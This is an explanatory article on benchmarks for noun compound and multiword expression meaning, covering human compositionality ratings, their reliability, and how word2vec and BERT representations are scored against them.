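# Benchmarks for compound and multiword meaning in text representations and language models

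## Phrase meaning and how computers represent it

English speakers combine words to name and describe things, and the resulting phrase often means something other than the sum of its words. Olive oil is made from olives, but baby oil is made for babies. A guilt trip is an attempt to make someone feel guilty, not a journey. Hot tea has a high temperature, while a hot debate is a heated argument. Benchmarks for compound and multiword meaning are collections of such phrases that researchers use to measure how well a computer model captures what people understand by them. Each benchmark includes a set of human judgements, often called a gold standard, for instance on whether "trip" keeps its usual meaning in "guilt trip". A model scores well when its output agrees with those judgements.

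Shwartz and Dagan (2019), in *Still a Pain in the Neck*, distinguish two difficulties in interpreting multiword phrases. One is meaning shift, in which a word loses its usual meaning inside the phrase, as "trip" does in "guilt trip". The other is the implicit relation between the words, such as "made of" in "olive oil". Shwartz and Waterson (2018), in *Olive Oil is Made of Olives, Baby Oil is Made for Babies*, describe paraphrase as one way to make this relation explicit. For example, "student protest" can be paraphrased as a protest that students lead, sponsor or organise.

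Shifted meaning and implicit meaning call for different abilities. A sentence about a guilt trip usually contains clues that nobody is travelling, so the surrounding words help a reader recognize the shift. A sentence about baby oil seldom mentions what the oil is for, so the reader has to know already. The distinction is not always clear. A clothes tree is a piece of furniture, so "tree" has shifted, but the reader must still work out that clothes hang on it. The "hot" in "hot debate" could also be called a shifted word, but Shwartz and Dagan count it as implicit meaning because the reader has to supply the attribute that "hot" describes.

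### The phrases that the tests use

A noun compound consists of two or more nouns that together name one thing. In English, the last noun is the head and what comes before it is the modifier, so in "olive oil" the head is "oil" and the modifier is "olive". The words in a phrase are called its constituents. Compounds with the same head can have very different meanings. In the handbook chapter *Multiword Expressions*, Baldwin and Kim (2010) give the examples of a nut tree, which bears nuts, and a family tree, which is a diagram of descent. Some datasets also include adjective-noun phrases such as "hot tea".

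Other tests use phrases built around verbs. In a verb-particle construction, a short word like "on" or "off" changes the verb's meaning, so "carry on" has little to do with carrying. In a light verb construction, such as "make a decision", the noun supplies nearly all the meaning, so "decide" can replace the whole phrase. Idioms have a conventional meaning that someone new to the phrase could not guess from the words, such as "kick the bucket" for "die".

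Most of these are multiword expressions, combinations of words that behave as a unit and are idiosyncratic in meaning, form or use. "By and large" is idiosyncratic in form because it joins a preposition to an adjective. "Many thanks" is idiosyncratic in use because only convention makes English speakers say it and never "several thanks". Baldwin and Kim give "eat chocolate" as an example of a combination that is not idiosyncratic in any way, so it is not a multiword expression. "Hot tea" is not one either, but it still belongs in the tests because ordinary combinations can also have meaning that their words don't state.

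The phrase "a pain in the neck", which recurs in the titles of this literature, goes back to *Multiword Expressions: A Pain in the Neck for NLP* (Sag, Baldwin and colleagues, 2002). NLP stands for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. A program that analyses sentences with a hand-written grammar needs an entry for every irregular phrase, and Baldwin and Kim report that missing entries were a significant source of errors. Listing every phrase was impractical because, by the estimates they cite, the number of multiword expressions a speaker knows is within an order of magnitude of the number of single words, and new ones like "carbon footprint" keep appearing. Multiword expressions also made translation harder. For example, Portuguese has a word-for-word match for "in the red", but a firm that is "in the black" in English is "in the blue" in Portuguese.

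### Compositionality comes in degrees

Compositionality is the degree to which a phrase's meaning follows from the meanings of its constituents. The survey *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models* (Miletić and Schulte im Walde, 2024) gives "climate change" as an example of a compositional phrase and "silver bullet" as one whose meaning is unrelated to its parts. Many phrases fall between the two. In a dataset that the survey samples, where higher ratings mean more compositional, the average human rating is 1.9 for "fairy tale", 4.4 for "insurance policy" and 4.7 for "birth rate". People also disagree more about some phrases than others, and the ratings have a spread of 1.3 for "fairy tale" but 0.5 for "birth rate".

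A single number per phrase doesn't show which word has lost its usual meaning. In "flea market" only the modifier has lost it, in "spelling bee" the head has, and in "snake oil", when it means a quack remedy, both have. Idioms also differ in whether their parts can be matched to parts of their meaning. Someone who already knows what "spill the beans" means can match "spill" with revealing and "beans" with a secret, and English speakers can accordingly move the parts and say that the beans were spilled. "Kick the bucket" allows no such matching. Whether a phrase is an idiom can also depend on the sentence around it. Baldwin and Kim contrast "Kim made a face at the policeman", where "made a face" is an idiom, with "Kim made a face in pottery class", where it is a literal description.

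Even when a phrase has a high compositionality rating, the reader must still work out how its words are related. "Insurance policy" and "birth rate" are both rated near the top of the scale, but the policy is about insurance, while the rate is something that births have. A bus driver drives a real bus, but the two words alone don't rule out a person who drives like a bus. A test that relies on compositionality ratings is therefore mainly a test of meaning shift. A model can get a perfect score without distinguishing the relation in "olive oil" from the one in "baby oil", so implicit relations need their own tests.

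### From words to vectors

A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to a word, phrase or sentence to stand for its meaning. Most representations are based on the distributional hypothesis, an idea from 1950s linguistics that words occurring in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates it with counts from Wikipedia. "Pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times and near "digital" 5 times, while "data" occurs near "cherry" 8 times and near "digital" 1,683 times. A word's counts form a crude vector.

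Static embeddings store this kind of information in a few hundred numbers per word. The best-known programs for making them are word2vec, GloVe and fastText. Word2vec starts from random vectors and runs through a large body of text. At each step it moves a word's vector ("apricot") closer to those of nearby words ("jam") and further from those of words drawn at random. Each word ends up with one fixed vector, so "trip" has the same numbers in "a train trip" and "a guilt trip". To get a vector for a whole phrase, a tester can add or average the vectors of its words. The tester can also treat "guilt trip" as a single word in the training text, so that the program learns a dedicated vector from the phrase's own surroundings. A dedicated vector can capture meaning that the phrase adds to its words, which averaging cannot, but only if the phrase occurs often enough in the text.

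A contextual embedding is a vector that a model computes for a word anew in each sentence. The most studied source of these vectors is BERT, a model trained to guess hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. BERT processes a sentence in 12 successive steps, called layers. Each layer computes a new vector of 768 numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one), using information from the other tokens in the sentence. A word therefore has 12 vectors in each sentence, and the tester must choose which to use. Jurafsky and Martin describe two common choices, taking the last layer alone or averaging the last four.

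The choice of layer can change a result. According to Miletić and Schulte im Walde, higher layers encode which sense a word has in its sentence, while information about the word in general is easier to extract from lower layers. A weak score may therefore reflect the layer rather than the model. Reading direction can also matter. GPT-family models process text from left to right, so in "guilt trip" they compute the vector for "guilt" before they reach "trip", and the modifier's vector cannot reflect the head. In BERT it can, because BERT uses context from both sides.

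Testing vectors requires a way to get answers from them. The simplest way is to measure how similar two vectors are. The other common way is to use a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's frozen representations to see what information can be read from them. "Frozen" means that training changes the classifier but not the model. Shwartz and Dagan used probes in their six classification tasks and deliberately kept the classifiers simple so that they could credit any success to the vectors.

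A tester can also question a large language model directly. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and it writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the procedure. A prompt is the text that it continues. "What is a guilt trip?" works as a prompt because an answer is a likely continuation of a question. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples and a few-shot prompt contains a few. The tester scores the generated text, not the model's vectors. Jurafsky and Martin report that the main benefit of solved examples seems to be showing the model the task and the output format, and that examples with wrong answers can still raise a score. A model that interprets compounds better after seeing three solved ones may therefore have learned only what kind of answer the tester wants.

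### How the tests keep score

Tests that compare vectors mostly use cosine similarity, which measures how far two vectors point in the same direction:

cosine(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. With the invented vectors (3, 4) for "oil" and (4, 3) for "olive oil", the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, each length is 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. A vector of (4, −3) would have a cosine of 0 with "oil". The cosine ranges from 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction to −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. Frequent words tend to have longer vectors, so without dividing by length they would tend to get high scores regardless of meaning. In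 the Wikipedia example, using only the counts for "pie", "data" and "computer", Jurafsky and Martin get 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

Cosines between contextual embeddings need more care to interpret. In the last layer of BERT, two words picked at random can have a cosine close to 1 because a few positions in the vector hold very large values and dominate the sum. A cosine of 0.9 between a phrase and one of its words may therefore be no evidence that their meanings are similar. The usual fix is to standardise the vectors first by subtracting the average for each position and dividing by its standard deviation. Even then, Jurafsky and Martin note that cosine tends to understate how similar people find very frequent words.

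Where the answer key consists of ratings, researchers ask whether the model's scores rise and fall with the human ones. Rank correlation does this by comparing orderings. The usual version is Spearman's ρ (rho), which is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Here are the three compounds from above with their human ratings and some invented model scores:

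| Compound | Human rating | Model score (invented) | Human rank | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fairy tale | 1.9 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| insurance policy | 4.4 | 0.80 | 2 | 3 |
| birth rate | 4.7 | 0.72 | 3 | 2 |

When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here the differences are 0, 1 and 1, so S is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Some papers instead report Pearson's r, which uses the scores themselves and measures how close their relationship is to a straight line. For the same table, r is about 0.97. ρ is much lower because the model swaps two compounds that people rate only 0.3 apart, a difference smaller than the spread of the ratings for either one. Three items are far too few for a real test, but in larger sets too, a ρ from one paper can't be compared with an r from another, and many near-ties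 make it hard for any model to reach a high ρ.

When the answer key consists of labels, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. A model that labels 15 of 20 phrases correctly has an accuracy of 75%. Whether that is a good score depends on how common each label is in the key. The majority baseline is the score from giving every test item the most common label in the training data. If most training phrases are literal, this means answering "literal" every time, which scores 70% when 14 of the 20 test phrases are literal. If only 8 are literal, the baseline is 40%, so it can fall below 50% even on a test with two labels.

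A more sophisticated baseline predicts the label from one word of the phrase. Suppose that most training phrases with the verb "get" are true verb-particle constructions. A program that labels every test phrase with "get" as a true construction may then do rather well, though it has learned only a fact about "get". A probe can learn the same shortcut. The standard defence is a lexical split, which divides the data so that a chosen word of the phrase never appears in both training and test items. Under a split by head, if "olive oil" is in the training set, no compound that ends in "oil" is in the test set. The split controls only the chosen word, so "olive" may still appear in both sets.

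Model scores are also compared with a human reference score, which is what people score on the same test. It rarely reaches 100%, since some phrases are ambiguous and some entries in the answer key are doubtful. A model that scores 75% has covered a quarter of the distance from the baseline to the human score if those are 70% and 90%, but five sixths of it if they are 50% and 80%.

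## How people's ratings of compositionality become an answer key

To produce a rating such as 1.9 for "fairy tale", researchers choose the compound, word a question about it, set a scale, recruit raters and average their answers. A different choice at any step could have produced a different number. Several later rating sets follow the procedure in *An Empirical Study on Compositionality in Compound Nouns* (Reddy, McCarthy and Manandhar, 2011), so this section describes it in detail.

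### Ninety compounds, 270 questions

Reddy and colleagues wanted compounds of four kinds: those in which both words are literal ("swimming pool"), only the first is ("night owl"), only the second is ("zebra crossing") or neither is ("smoking gun"). They looked for candidates in WordNet, a dictionary database that links each noun to more general nouns. They took a word to be literal if it appeared in the compound's definition or among the compound's more general terms. Both words of "swimming pool" count as literal, because its definition mentions swimming and WordNet lists it as a kind of pool. Two of the classes had too few compounds, so they added more from Wiktionary by hand. The final 90 all occur at least 50 times in ukWaC, a large collection of British web text.

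Reddy and colleagues equated compositionality with literalness. They asked raters to score, from 0 to 5, how literal each compound was and how literal each of its words was within it, such as "trip" in "guilt trip". This gave three questions per compound and 270 in all. They posted each question as a separate task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, so that raters would not calculate a compound's score from the scores they had just given its words. Because many compounds have more than one meaning, each rater read five sentences from ukWaC, picked the definition that fitted most of them, and rated the compound in that sense.

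Thirty people answered each question, which gave 8,100 answers. Reddy and colleagues then cleaned them. They threw out all the work of raters whose scores ran against everyone else's and kept all the work of those who agreed well with the others (an average rank correlation above 0.6). From everybody else they kept an answer only if it lay within 1.5 points of the average for that question. The averages of the remaining answers are the answer key. Here are some of them, with the standard deviation, which shows how widely the answers spread around the average:

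| Compound | Whole phrase | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| climate change | 4.97 ± 0.18 | 4.90 ± 0.30 | 4.83 ± 0.38 |
| brass ring | 3.72 ± 1.84 | 3.73 ± 1.95 | 3.87 ± 1.98 |
| face value | 3.04 ± 0.88 | 1.39 ± 1.11 | 4.64 ± 0.81 |
| guilt trip | 2.19 ± 1.16 | 4.71 ± 0.59 | 0.86 ± 0.94 |
| flea market | 1.52 ± 1.13 | 0.38 ± 0.81 | 4.71 ± 0.84 |
| cloud nine | 0.33 ± 0.54 | 0.47 ± 0.62 | 0.23 ± 0.42 |

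Reddy and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the two word scores accounted for 94% of the variation in phrase scores, while the first word alone accounted for 61% and the second for 51%. People judge a phrase fairly idiomatic even if only one of its words has lost its literal meaning, so phrases usually score below the average of their two words. Raters gave "guilt trip" 2.19 and "flea market" 1.52, while the averages would be 2.79 and 2.55. The geometric mean (the square root of the two scores multiplied together) comes closer, at 2.01 and 1.34, because one low score pulls it down.

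### Larger sets and other languages

Most later tests of noun compounds draw on the set in *Unsupervised Compositionality Prediction of Nominal Compounds* (Cordeiro, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2019). It adds 190 English compounds to the original 90 and introduces sets of 180 each for French and Portuguese. The English additions include adjective-noun phrases such as "wet blanket", and all the French and Portuguese compounds pair a noun with an adjective, like Portuguese *buraco negro*, "black hole". Cordeiro and colleagues picked the compounds by hand, aiming for equal shares of compositional, partly compositional and idiomatic ones.

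The questionnaire used by Cordeiro and colleagues differs from the earlier one in a few ways. One person answered all three questions about a compound, after reading three sentences that used it in the same sense. The wording was also more concrete: is a busy bee always literally a bee, is it always literally busy, and is it always literally a bee that is busy? Before rating anything, the participant had to supply two or three synonyms. This made the ratings more consistent and exposed people who had misunderstood the compound. In a pilot that put the rating questions first, participants more often contradicted themselves, for example by calling a compound non-compositional in one answer and compositional in the next. Cordeiro and colleagues kept the scale from 0 to 5 because its six points leave no middle option for undecided raters. The average number of answers per compound ranged from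 15 in French to 32 in Portuguese.

*Probing BERT for German Compound Semantics* (Miletić, Schmid and Schulte im Walde, 2025) describes a larger German set of 868 compounds, for which between 5 and 13 experts rated each constituent from 1 to 6. Its compilers included many compounds that share a word, such as 15 that end in *Kette* ("chain"), including the words for a mountain chain, a hotel chain and a necklace. Miletić and colleagues caution that the English and German sets used different strategies to select compounds, so a difference in scores between the languages may partly reflect that choice. *Feature-Comp-NN* (Schulte im Walde) presents a newer German collection of 1,099 compounds. Judges paraphrased each compound and listed the features that its words contribute before they rated it, which extends the synonym step. *Fruitcakes and Cupcakes Emerging from Noise* (Godbersen, Kurtyigit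 and colleagues) presents the newest English set, which has ratings for each constituent and covers compounds of varying concreteness.

Hand selection gives every part of the scale a fair number of compounds, but ordinary text has a different mix. Farahmand (2019), in *A Multivariate Model for Representing Semantic Non-Compositionality*, objected that the 90 original compounds cluster at the two ends of the scale with few in between, whereas a random sample would be mostly compositional. The first point is overstated, since 30 of the 90 phrase scores are at least 2 and below 4, and a perfectly even spread would put 36 there. The second looks right. When Irish annotators marked 270 two-word noun compounds in running text, for a study described below, only 39 came out as non-compositional.

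This affects how impressive a model's score is. If a third of the items are plainly literal and a third plainly idiomatic, a model can reach a high rank correlation by telling the two groups apart, even if it orders the compounds within each group poorly. A model could also earn some credit just by registering how common a compound is. Cordeiro and colleagues found that more frequent compounds tend to have higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 for their new English compounds and 0.6 for French. *Collecting and investigating features of compositionality ratings* (Schulte im Walde, 2024) recommends balancing the compounds by frequency as a minimum, and testing models on subsets of similar compounds as well as on the whole set.

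### Disagreement and the middle of the scale

The ratings of 1.9 for "fairy tale" and 4.7 for "birth rate", which Miletić and Schulte im Walde sampled, come from the set of Cordeiro and colleagues. The list printed in the original article gives averages of 1.68 and 4.60, so anyone comparing two results should check that both used the same numbers. With about 20 answers per compound, the standard deviation of 1.3 for "fairy tale" leaves its average uncertain by roughly ±0.6, while the standard deviation of 0.5 for "birth rate" gives a margin of about ±0.2. "Ghost town" at 1.50 and "hard drive" at 2.17 are both within the margin for "fairy tale", so the order of these three in the answer key is partly due to chance.

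Some of the contrast between the two compounds is due to the scale. An average of 4.7 is only possible if nearly everyone answers 4 or 5, so the standard deviation can't exceed about 1.2. At an average of 1.9, it could reach 2.4. Cordeiro and colleagues found the same pattern in all three languages: raters agreed most about compounds at either end of the scale and least about those in between.

An average near the middle can also mean that raters agreed a phrase is partly literal, or that they split between the extremes. "Face value" scores 3.04 with a standard deviation of 0.88, so most raters considered it partly literal. "Brass ring" scores 3.72 with a deviation of 1.84, which is more than the 1.71 that random answering would produce. It can mean a ring made of brass or a prize, and many raters must have chosen one extreme or the other. Reddy and colleagues flagged 15 of their 90 compounds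 because at least one of the three scores had a deviation above 1.5. Only 5, or about 6%, exceeded that threshold on the phrase score, compared with 14% to 23% in the newer sets. Much of that gap may come from the cleaning, since discarding answers far from the average reduces the deviation.

Cordeiro and colleagues had one expert rate all 180 Portuguese compounds twice, a month apart, and the rank correlation between the two rounds was 0.77. They treat this as a rough upper bound for models, though it isn't a strict one. An average over 30 people is steadier than any one person's ratings, so a model could in principle match that average more closely than the expert's two rounds matched each other.

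### A phrase in general and a phrase in a sentence

Both sets give each compound a single general score, known as a type-level score. A token-level score rates the phrase in one particular sentence (here a "token" is an occurrence of the phrase, not a piece of a word). *Assessing the Representations of Idiomaticity in Vector Models* (Garcia, Kramer Vieira and colleagues, 2021) compares the two. It reuses the general scores for the 280 English and 180 Portuguese compounds and adds new ones for each compound in three separate sentences. For example, a rater would read a sentence about women breaking through the glass ceiling of British business, then score how literally the ceiling is a ceiling, how literally it is made of glass, and how far the phrase is the sum of its parts. About ten people rated each English sentence.

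Individual raters agreed poorly. Garcia and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In English, α was 0.30 for the two raters with the most sentences in common and 0.22 for the top three. The Portuguese figures were 0.52 and 0.44. Yet the average sentence ratings for each compound had a rank correlation with the general scores of 0.92 in English and 0.90 in Portuguese. Averaging explains much of this, because each English compound's new score combines about 31 answers and differences between raters largely cancel out. The balanced selection of compounds also raises the correlation, which is 0.71 within the idiomatic English compounds alone and 0.66 within the compositional ones.

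The close match also has a simpler cause. Garcia and colleagues reused the sentences that raters had read before giving the "general" scores, and all three sentences for each compound use it in the same sense. The dataset therefore can't show how ratings change when a phrase switches from idiomatic to literal, but it does record smaller variation. "Disc jockey" has a general score of 1.25, and its three sentences scored 1.2, 1.7 and 2.5, with the highest score for a sentence about wedding equipment. With ten raters per sentence, some of these gaps will be chance. In other cases, the familiar meaning of a phrase seems to have misled raters, as when they marked "brass ring" as idiomatic in a sentence about drawers with a brass ring pull, where it plainly means a ring made of brass.

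### Three annotators of Irish

Most of these datasets depend on crowd workers, who are available for few languages. *Annotating Compositionality Scores for Irish Noun Compounds is Hard Work* (Walsh, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) used three annotators, two highly advanced speakers and one at upper-intermediate level. They worked on official and literary prose, news, web text, and folklore that schoolchildren collected in the 1930s. The guidelines illustrate the scale with three compounds built on *mac*, "son". *Mac tíre*, literally "son of land", means "wolf" and scores 0. *Mac léinn*, "son of learning", means "student" and scores 1. *Mac dearthár*, "son of a brother", means "nephew" and scores 5.

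Walsh and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Over three rounds of training, kappa for the three pairs of annotators ranged from 0.30 to 0.64. Averaged across rounds, the pairs scored 0.51, 0.46 and 0.44 (the paper's table lists averages of 0.54, 0.49 and 0.49, which don't match its other rows). Practice did not clearly help, since two of the pairs agreed least in the second round. Agreement was no better on a five-point scale than on a six-point one.

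Some compounds are hard to rate for compositionality. The Irish name for Dublin, *Baile Átha Cliath*, means "town of wattled fords", but the fords are gone and people now use it simply as a name, so the annotators gave all names a 0 by default. Technical terms such as the Irish for "machine translation" were hard for anyone outside the field to rate. After such disagreements, Walsh and colleagues had annotators also record how familiar each compound was and how confident they felt, and about half of the 270 compounds were marked low-confidence. Reusing an English answer key would not have helped much, because only 30 of the 280 English compounds have a two-word equivalent in Irish.

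### Ratings by decade

A phrase's compositionality may change while the answer key stays the same, and Dublin's name is an extreme case. Some linguists expect compounds to start out as plain combinations of words and become less transparent with use. In *Losing My Composure*, Jenkins, Raimundo Schulz and colleagues (2026) tested this on 23 German and 26 English compounds. They drew sentences from historical text collections covering the 1680s to the 1920s for German and the 1810s to the 2000s for English. For each compound, they used up to ten sentences per decade, in a window of up to five decades around a jump in its frequency. Present-day raters then scored from 0 to 5 how strongly the compound's meaning related to each of its two words.

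Between the first and last decade of a window, ratings fell by an average of 0.0012 points in German and 0.0161 in English, which is tiny on a scale of 0 to 5 and much smaller than the usual variation from one decade to the next. One of the clearer declines was in *Donnerwetter*, a German word for a thunderstorm that also became an exclamation, where the rating for *Wetter* ("weather") fell by 0.23 in the window around the 1740s. The ratings were also noisy. Even after Jenkins and colleagues removed unreliable raters, α was only 0.32 for English and 0.41 for German, and they warn that people found the middle of the scale hard to interpret. In two sentences from the 1860s that clearly involve doors made of iron, "iron" averaged only 3.28 and 2.66.

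If ordinary compounds change this little in meaning over half a century, a rating from 2011 is still usable in a fixed answer key, and disagreement among raters causes more error than the rating's age. But the compounds had to be common over many decades to be included, and only 19 of the 210 noun-noun compounds from earlier rating sets qualified. This requirement favours stable, transparent compounds such as "church bell" and "cherry tree" over recent coinages, whose meanings are more likely to be changing.

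A constituent's usual meaning can also change while the compound's meaning stays the same. Jenkins and colleagues discuss "web site", for which raters in 2011 gave "web" a literalness score of 2.68, although the word began as a metaphor from spiders' webs. The raters were shown a definition that mentioned the World Wide Web, which many people probably considered an ordinary meaning of "web" by then. Raters might have given a lower score in 1995, and might give a higher one today. A model trained on recent text may therefore place "web" closer to "web site" than the answer key does and lose marks for following current usage.

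## Comparing a phrase's vector with the vectors of its words

The oldest automatic test of compositionality measures how close a compound's vector is to the vectors of its words, such as "web site" to "web". A compound that means roughly what its words mean should appear in similar contexts to them, so a program that learns vectors from context should place it near them. "Climate change" appears in text about weather and warming, as "climate" does, while "cloud nine" appears near words for happiness rather than words for the sky or arithmetic. By 2001, researchers were using the cosine to look for such gaps between compounds and their words.

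Cordeiro and colleagues first learned a vector for each compound, treating it as a single word, and vectors for its two words from their other occurrences. They then combined the two word vectors into a second vector for the compound and took the cosine between it and the learned one. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between these cosines and the human ratings. They used the ratings only in this last step, not for training.

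### The formula and a worked example

The artificial vector is a weighted sum:

composed = β × head / |head| + (1 − β) × modifier / |modifier|

score = cosine(learned, composed)

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the head counts. At 0.5 both words count equally. Dividing each vector by its length keeps the more frequent word from dominating the sum.

The vectors in this example are invented and have only three numbers each. The ratings are the real ones from Reddy and colleagues.

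| | climate change | cloud nine |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier | climate (3, 4, 0), length 5 | cloud (4, 0, 3), length 5 |
| Head | change (0, 8, 6), length 10 | nine (0, 0, 2), length 2 |
| Modifier divided by its length | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0.6) |
| Head divided by its length | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Composed vector, β = 0.5 | (0.3, 0.8, 0.3) | (0.4, 0, 0.8) |
| Learned vector | (2, 4, 4), length 6 | (4, 8, 1), length 9 |
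| Cosine | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Human rating (0 to 5) | 4.97 | 0.33 |

For "climate change", the dot product of the learned and composed vectors is 0.6 + 3.2 + 1.2 = 5.0. The composed vector has a length of about 0.906, so the cosine is 5.0 / (6 × 0.906) = 0.92. For "cloud nine", the dot product is 1.6 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.4 and the cosine is 2.4 / (9 × 0.894) = 0.30. The second position has a large value in the learned vector for "cloud nine" but is zero in the vectors of both words, so it represents a part of the phrase's meaning that neither word has.

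A low cosine is evidence of an opaque compound only if the learned vector is good and the rule for combining the words is right, and neither is guaranteed. "Brass ring" has a single vector covering both the prize and the metal ring. Five of the 180 English compounds in Cordeiro and colleagues' main comparison didn't occur in their corpus of 2.25 billion words.

### Other ways to combine two words

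A composition function is a rule for turning word vectors into a phrase vector. In 2008, Jeff Mitchell and Mirella Lapata described the two simplest kinds, which are adding the vectors and multiplying the numbers in matching positions. Multiplying (3, 4, 0) by (0, 8, 6) gives (0, 32, 0), which keeps only what the two words have in common. Multiplication mostly did worse than addition in the earlier work on compounds that Cordeiro and colleagues review.

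Adding word vectors has a weakness with adjectives, because "hot" contributes the same numbers to "hot tea" as to "hot debate". In 2010 Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli proposed representing each noun as a vector and each adjective as a matrix, a grid of numbers that converts one vector into another. To get the matrix for "hot", a program collects phrases like "hot tea" and "hot soup" and finds the matrix that best converts each noun's vector into the learned vector of its phrase. Every number in the result can depend on every number in the noun's vector, so the same matrix can change "tea" in one way and "debate" in another. But with vectors of 300 numbers, each adjective needs a matrix of 90,000 numbers, and estimating it well takes many phrases with that adjective.

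For noun compounds, researchers have used a simpler version with one matrix for all first words and one for all second words. Shen and Baayen (2026), in *Compound Interpretation Is Based on Analogy*, compared this model, called CAOSS, with a new one that works by analogy. They tested both models on 42,126 Mandarin words of two to four characters. CAOSS has 80,000 parameters to estimate from the training compounds, while the analogy model has none because it uses the vectors of known compounds directly.

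An English example makes the analogy easier to follow. To predict a vector for "olive oil", one takes all the other known compounds that end in "oil" and subtracts the first word from each: "corn oil" minus "corn", "baby oil" minus "baby" and so on. The average of these differences, which Shen and Baayen call a shift, approximates what "oil" typically contributes to a compound. The compounds that begin with "olive" give a shift for "olive" in the same way. The prediction is then

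predicted = (first word + second word + shift of first + shift of second) / 2

Shen and Baayen didn't use human ratings. They counted a prediction as correct if, among the vectors of all the words in the dataset, the one most similar to it belonged to the right compound. They held back a random 10% of the words, built the models from the rest, and repeated this 30 times. On the held-back words, the analogy model was correct 17% of the time and CAOSS 16%. They also built separate models for each word length:

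| Held-back words | Analogy model | CAOSS |
|---|---|---|
| Two characters | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Three characters | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Four characters | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The analogy model led by 26 percentage points on the words used to build the models, but part of that lead is circular. If no other compound contains either of a compound's words, both shifts contain the compound's own vector, and the formula returns exactly that vector. Among the four-character words, about 90% of constituents occur in only one compound, so the model's 99% accuracy on the words used to build it is close to looking up the answer. When such a compound is held back, there are no shifts to add, and the prediction is the average of the two word vectors. The model still found 69% of the held-back four-character words, which suggests that plain addition works well for long, transparent compounds.

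The CAOSS matrices were also close to addition. For two-character words, about 73% of their weight was in the diagonal entries, which only scale each number in a word's vector. More elaborate functions therefore gained little over a weighted sum on Mandarin, and the bigger obstacle was opacity. The word for "careless", *mahu*, combines the characters for "horse" and "tiger", and no general rule can derive its meaning from those two. Shen and Baayen conclude that readers can't reliably work out the meanings of two-character compounds from their parts alone.

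Retrieval accuracy can't show whether a miss is due to an opaque compound or a poor composition function. Human ratings help separate the two, since a model that misses mostly the compounds people find opaque is working as it should.

### Static vectors reach 0.73

Cordeiro and colleagues built 228 sets of vectors for each of their three languages. The sets differed in the program used, the number of neighbouring words it considered, the length of the vectors and the preparation of the text. For English, the best set came from word2vec and had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ratings of the 180 compounds. The best French result was 0.70 and the best Portuguese result 0.60, both from vectors based on co-occurrence counts. On the 90 compounds of Reddy and colleagues, the best correlation was 0.81, compared with the 0.71 that Reddy and colleagues had reached.

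The best vectors in all three languages used just one neighbouring word on each side, although Cordeiro and colleagues had assumed that a wider window would capture meaning better. Adding more text stopped helping after about a billion words.

They also tried other values of β, with these results for English:

| Composed vector | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Both words equally (β = 0.5) | 0.726 |
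| Head only (β = 1) | 0.555 |
| Modifier only (β = 0) | 0.677 |
| Best β for each compound | 0.730 |

Choosing the weight β separately for each compound made almost no difference in English and slightly lowered the correlation in French and Portuguese. This was the case even though words can contribute unequally to a compound, as "market" contributes more to "flea market" than "flea" does. The likely reason is that a separate weight can favour whichever word is closer in meaning to the compound, which makes an idiomatic compound look more transparent than it is. The Portuguese for "broken heart", *coração partido*, has a rating of only 1.06, and using a separate weight moved it 128 places further from its correct rank among the 540 compounds in the three languages.

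### BERT falls to 0.37 and climbs back to 0.71

Contextual embeddings at first did worse than static ones. In 2019 Nandakumar and colleagues got correlations (Pearson's r) between 0.15 and 0.60 from BERT, and its best results were about 0.2 below the best from static embeddings. Garcia and colleagues compared BERT's vectors for a compound with and without its context, and got correlations of at most 0.37 for English and 0.26 for Portuguese. They took this as a sign that such models don't capture idiomaticity as human annotators do.

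Miletić and Schulte im Walde point out in their survey that the fault may lie in how testers used BERT. BERT learns no dedicated vector for a compound, so the tester must decide which of its token vectors to compare. An earlier experiment tried out these decisions systematically. Miletić and Schulte im Walde (2023), in *A Systematic Search for Compound Semantics in Pretrained BERT Architectures*, scored the 280 English compounds in 41,496 different ways. The number comes from combining these options:

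- 91 choices of layers, which are all the unbroken runs that can be made from BERT's input layer and its 12 processing layers
- 19 comparisons between the modifier, the head, the whole compound, the rest of the sentence, and a special token that BERT adds to represent the sentence as a whole
- 10, 100 or 1,000 example sentences per compound
- three choices between two options: adding or averaging vectors, using all sentences or only those of at least 20 words, and scoring each sentence separately or merging the sentences' vectors first

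The best setting reached 0.706. It used the first processing layer alone and 1,000 sentences per compound (fewer for the rarer compounds), and it compared the two words with the rest of the sentence:

score = cos(context, modifier) + cos(context, head) + cos(context, modifier) × cos(context, head)

The worst setting had a correlation of −0.649, so it ranked the compounds roughly in reverse order. The average over all settings was about 0.14. A tester who picked one setting at random would probably have concluded that BERT contains almost no information about compositionality.

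The 0.71 for BERT and the 0.73 for word2vec therefore come from different tests. The best BERT score measures how well the compound's two words fit the sentence around them, without using a learned or composed vector for the compound. In an invented sentence such as "we bought an old lamp at the flea market", "flea" is unrelated to lamps or buying, while in "her health insurance paid the hospital" both words of the compound fit the context. The BERT figure is based on 280 compounds and the word2vec figure on 180. Both methods depend on the contexts in which a compound occurs.

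### Why the early layers did best

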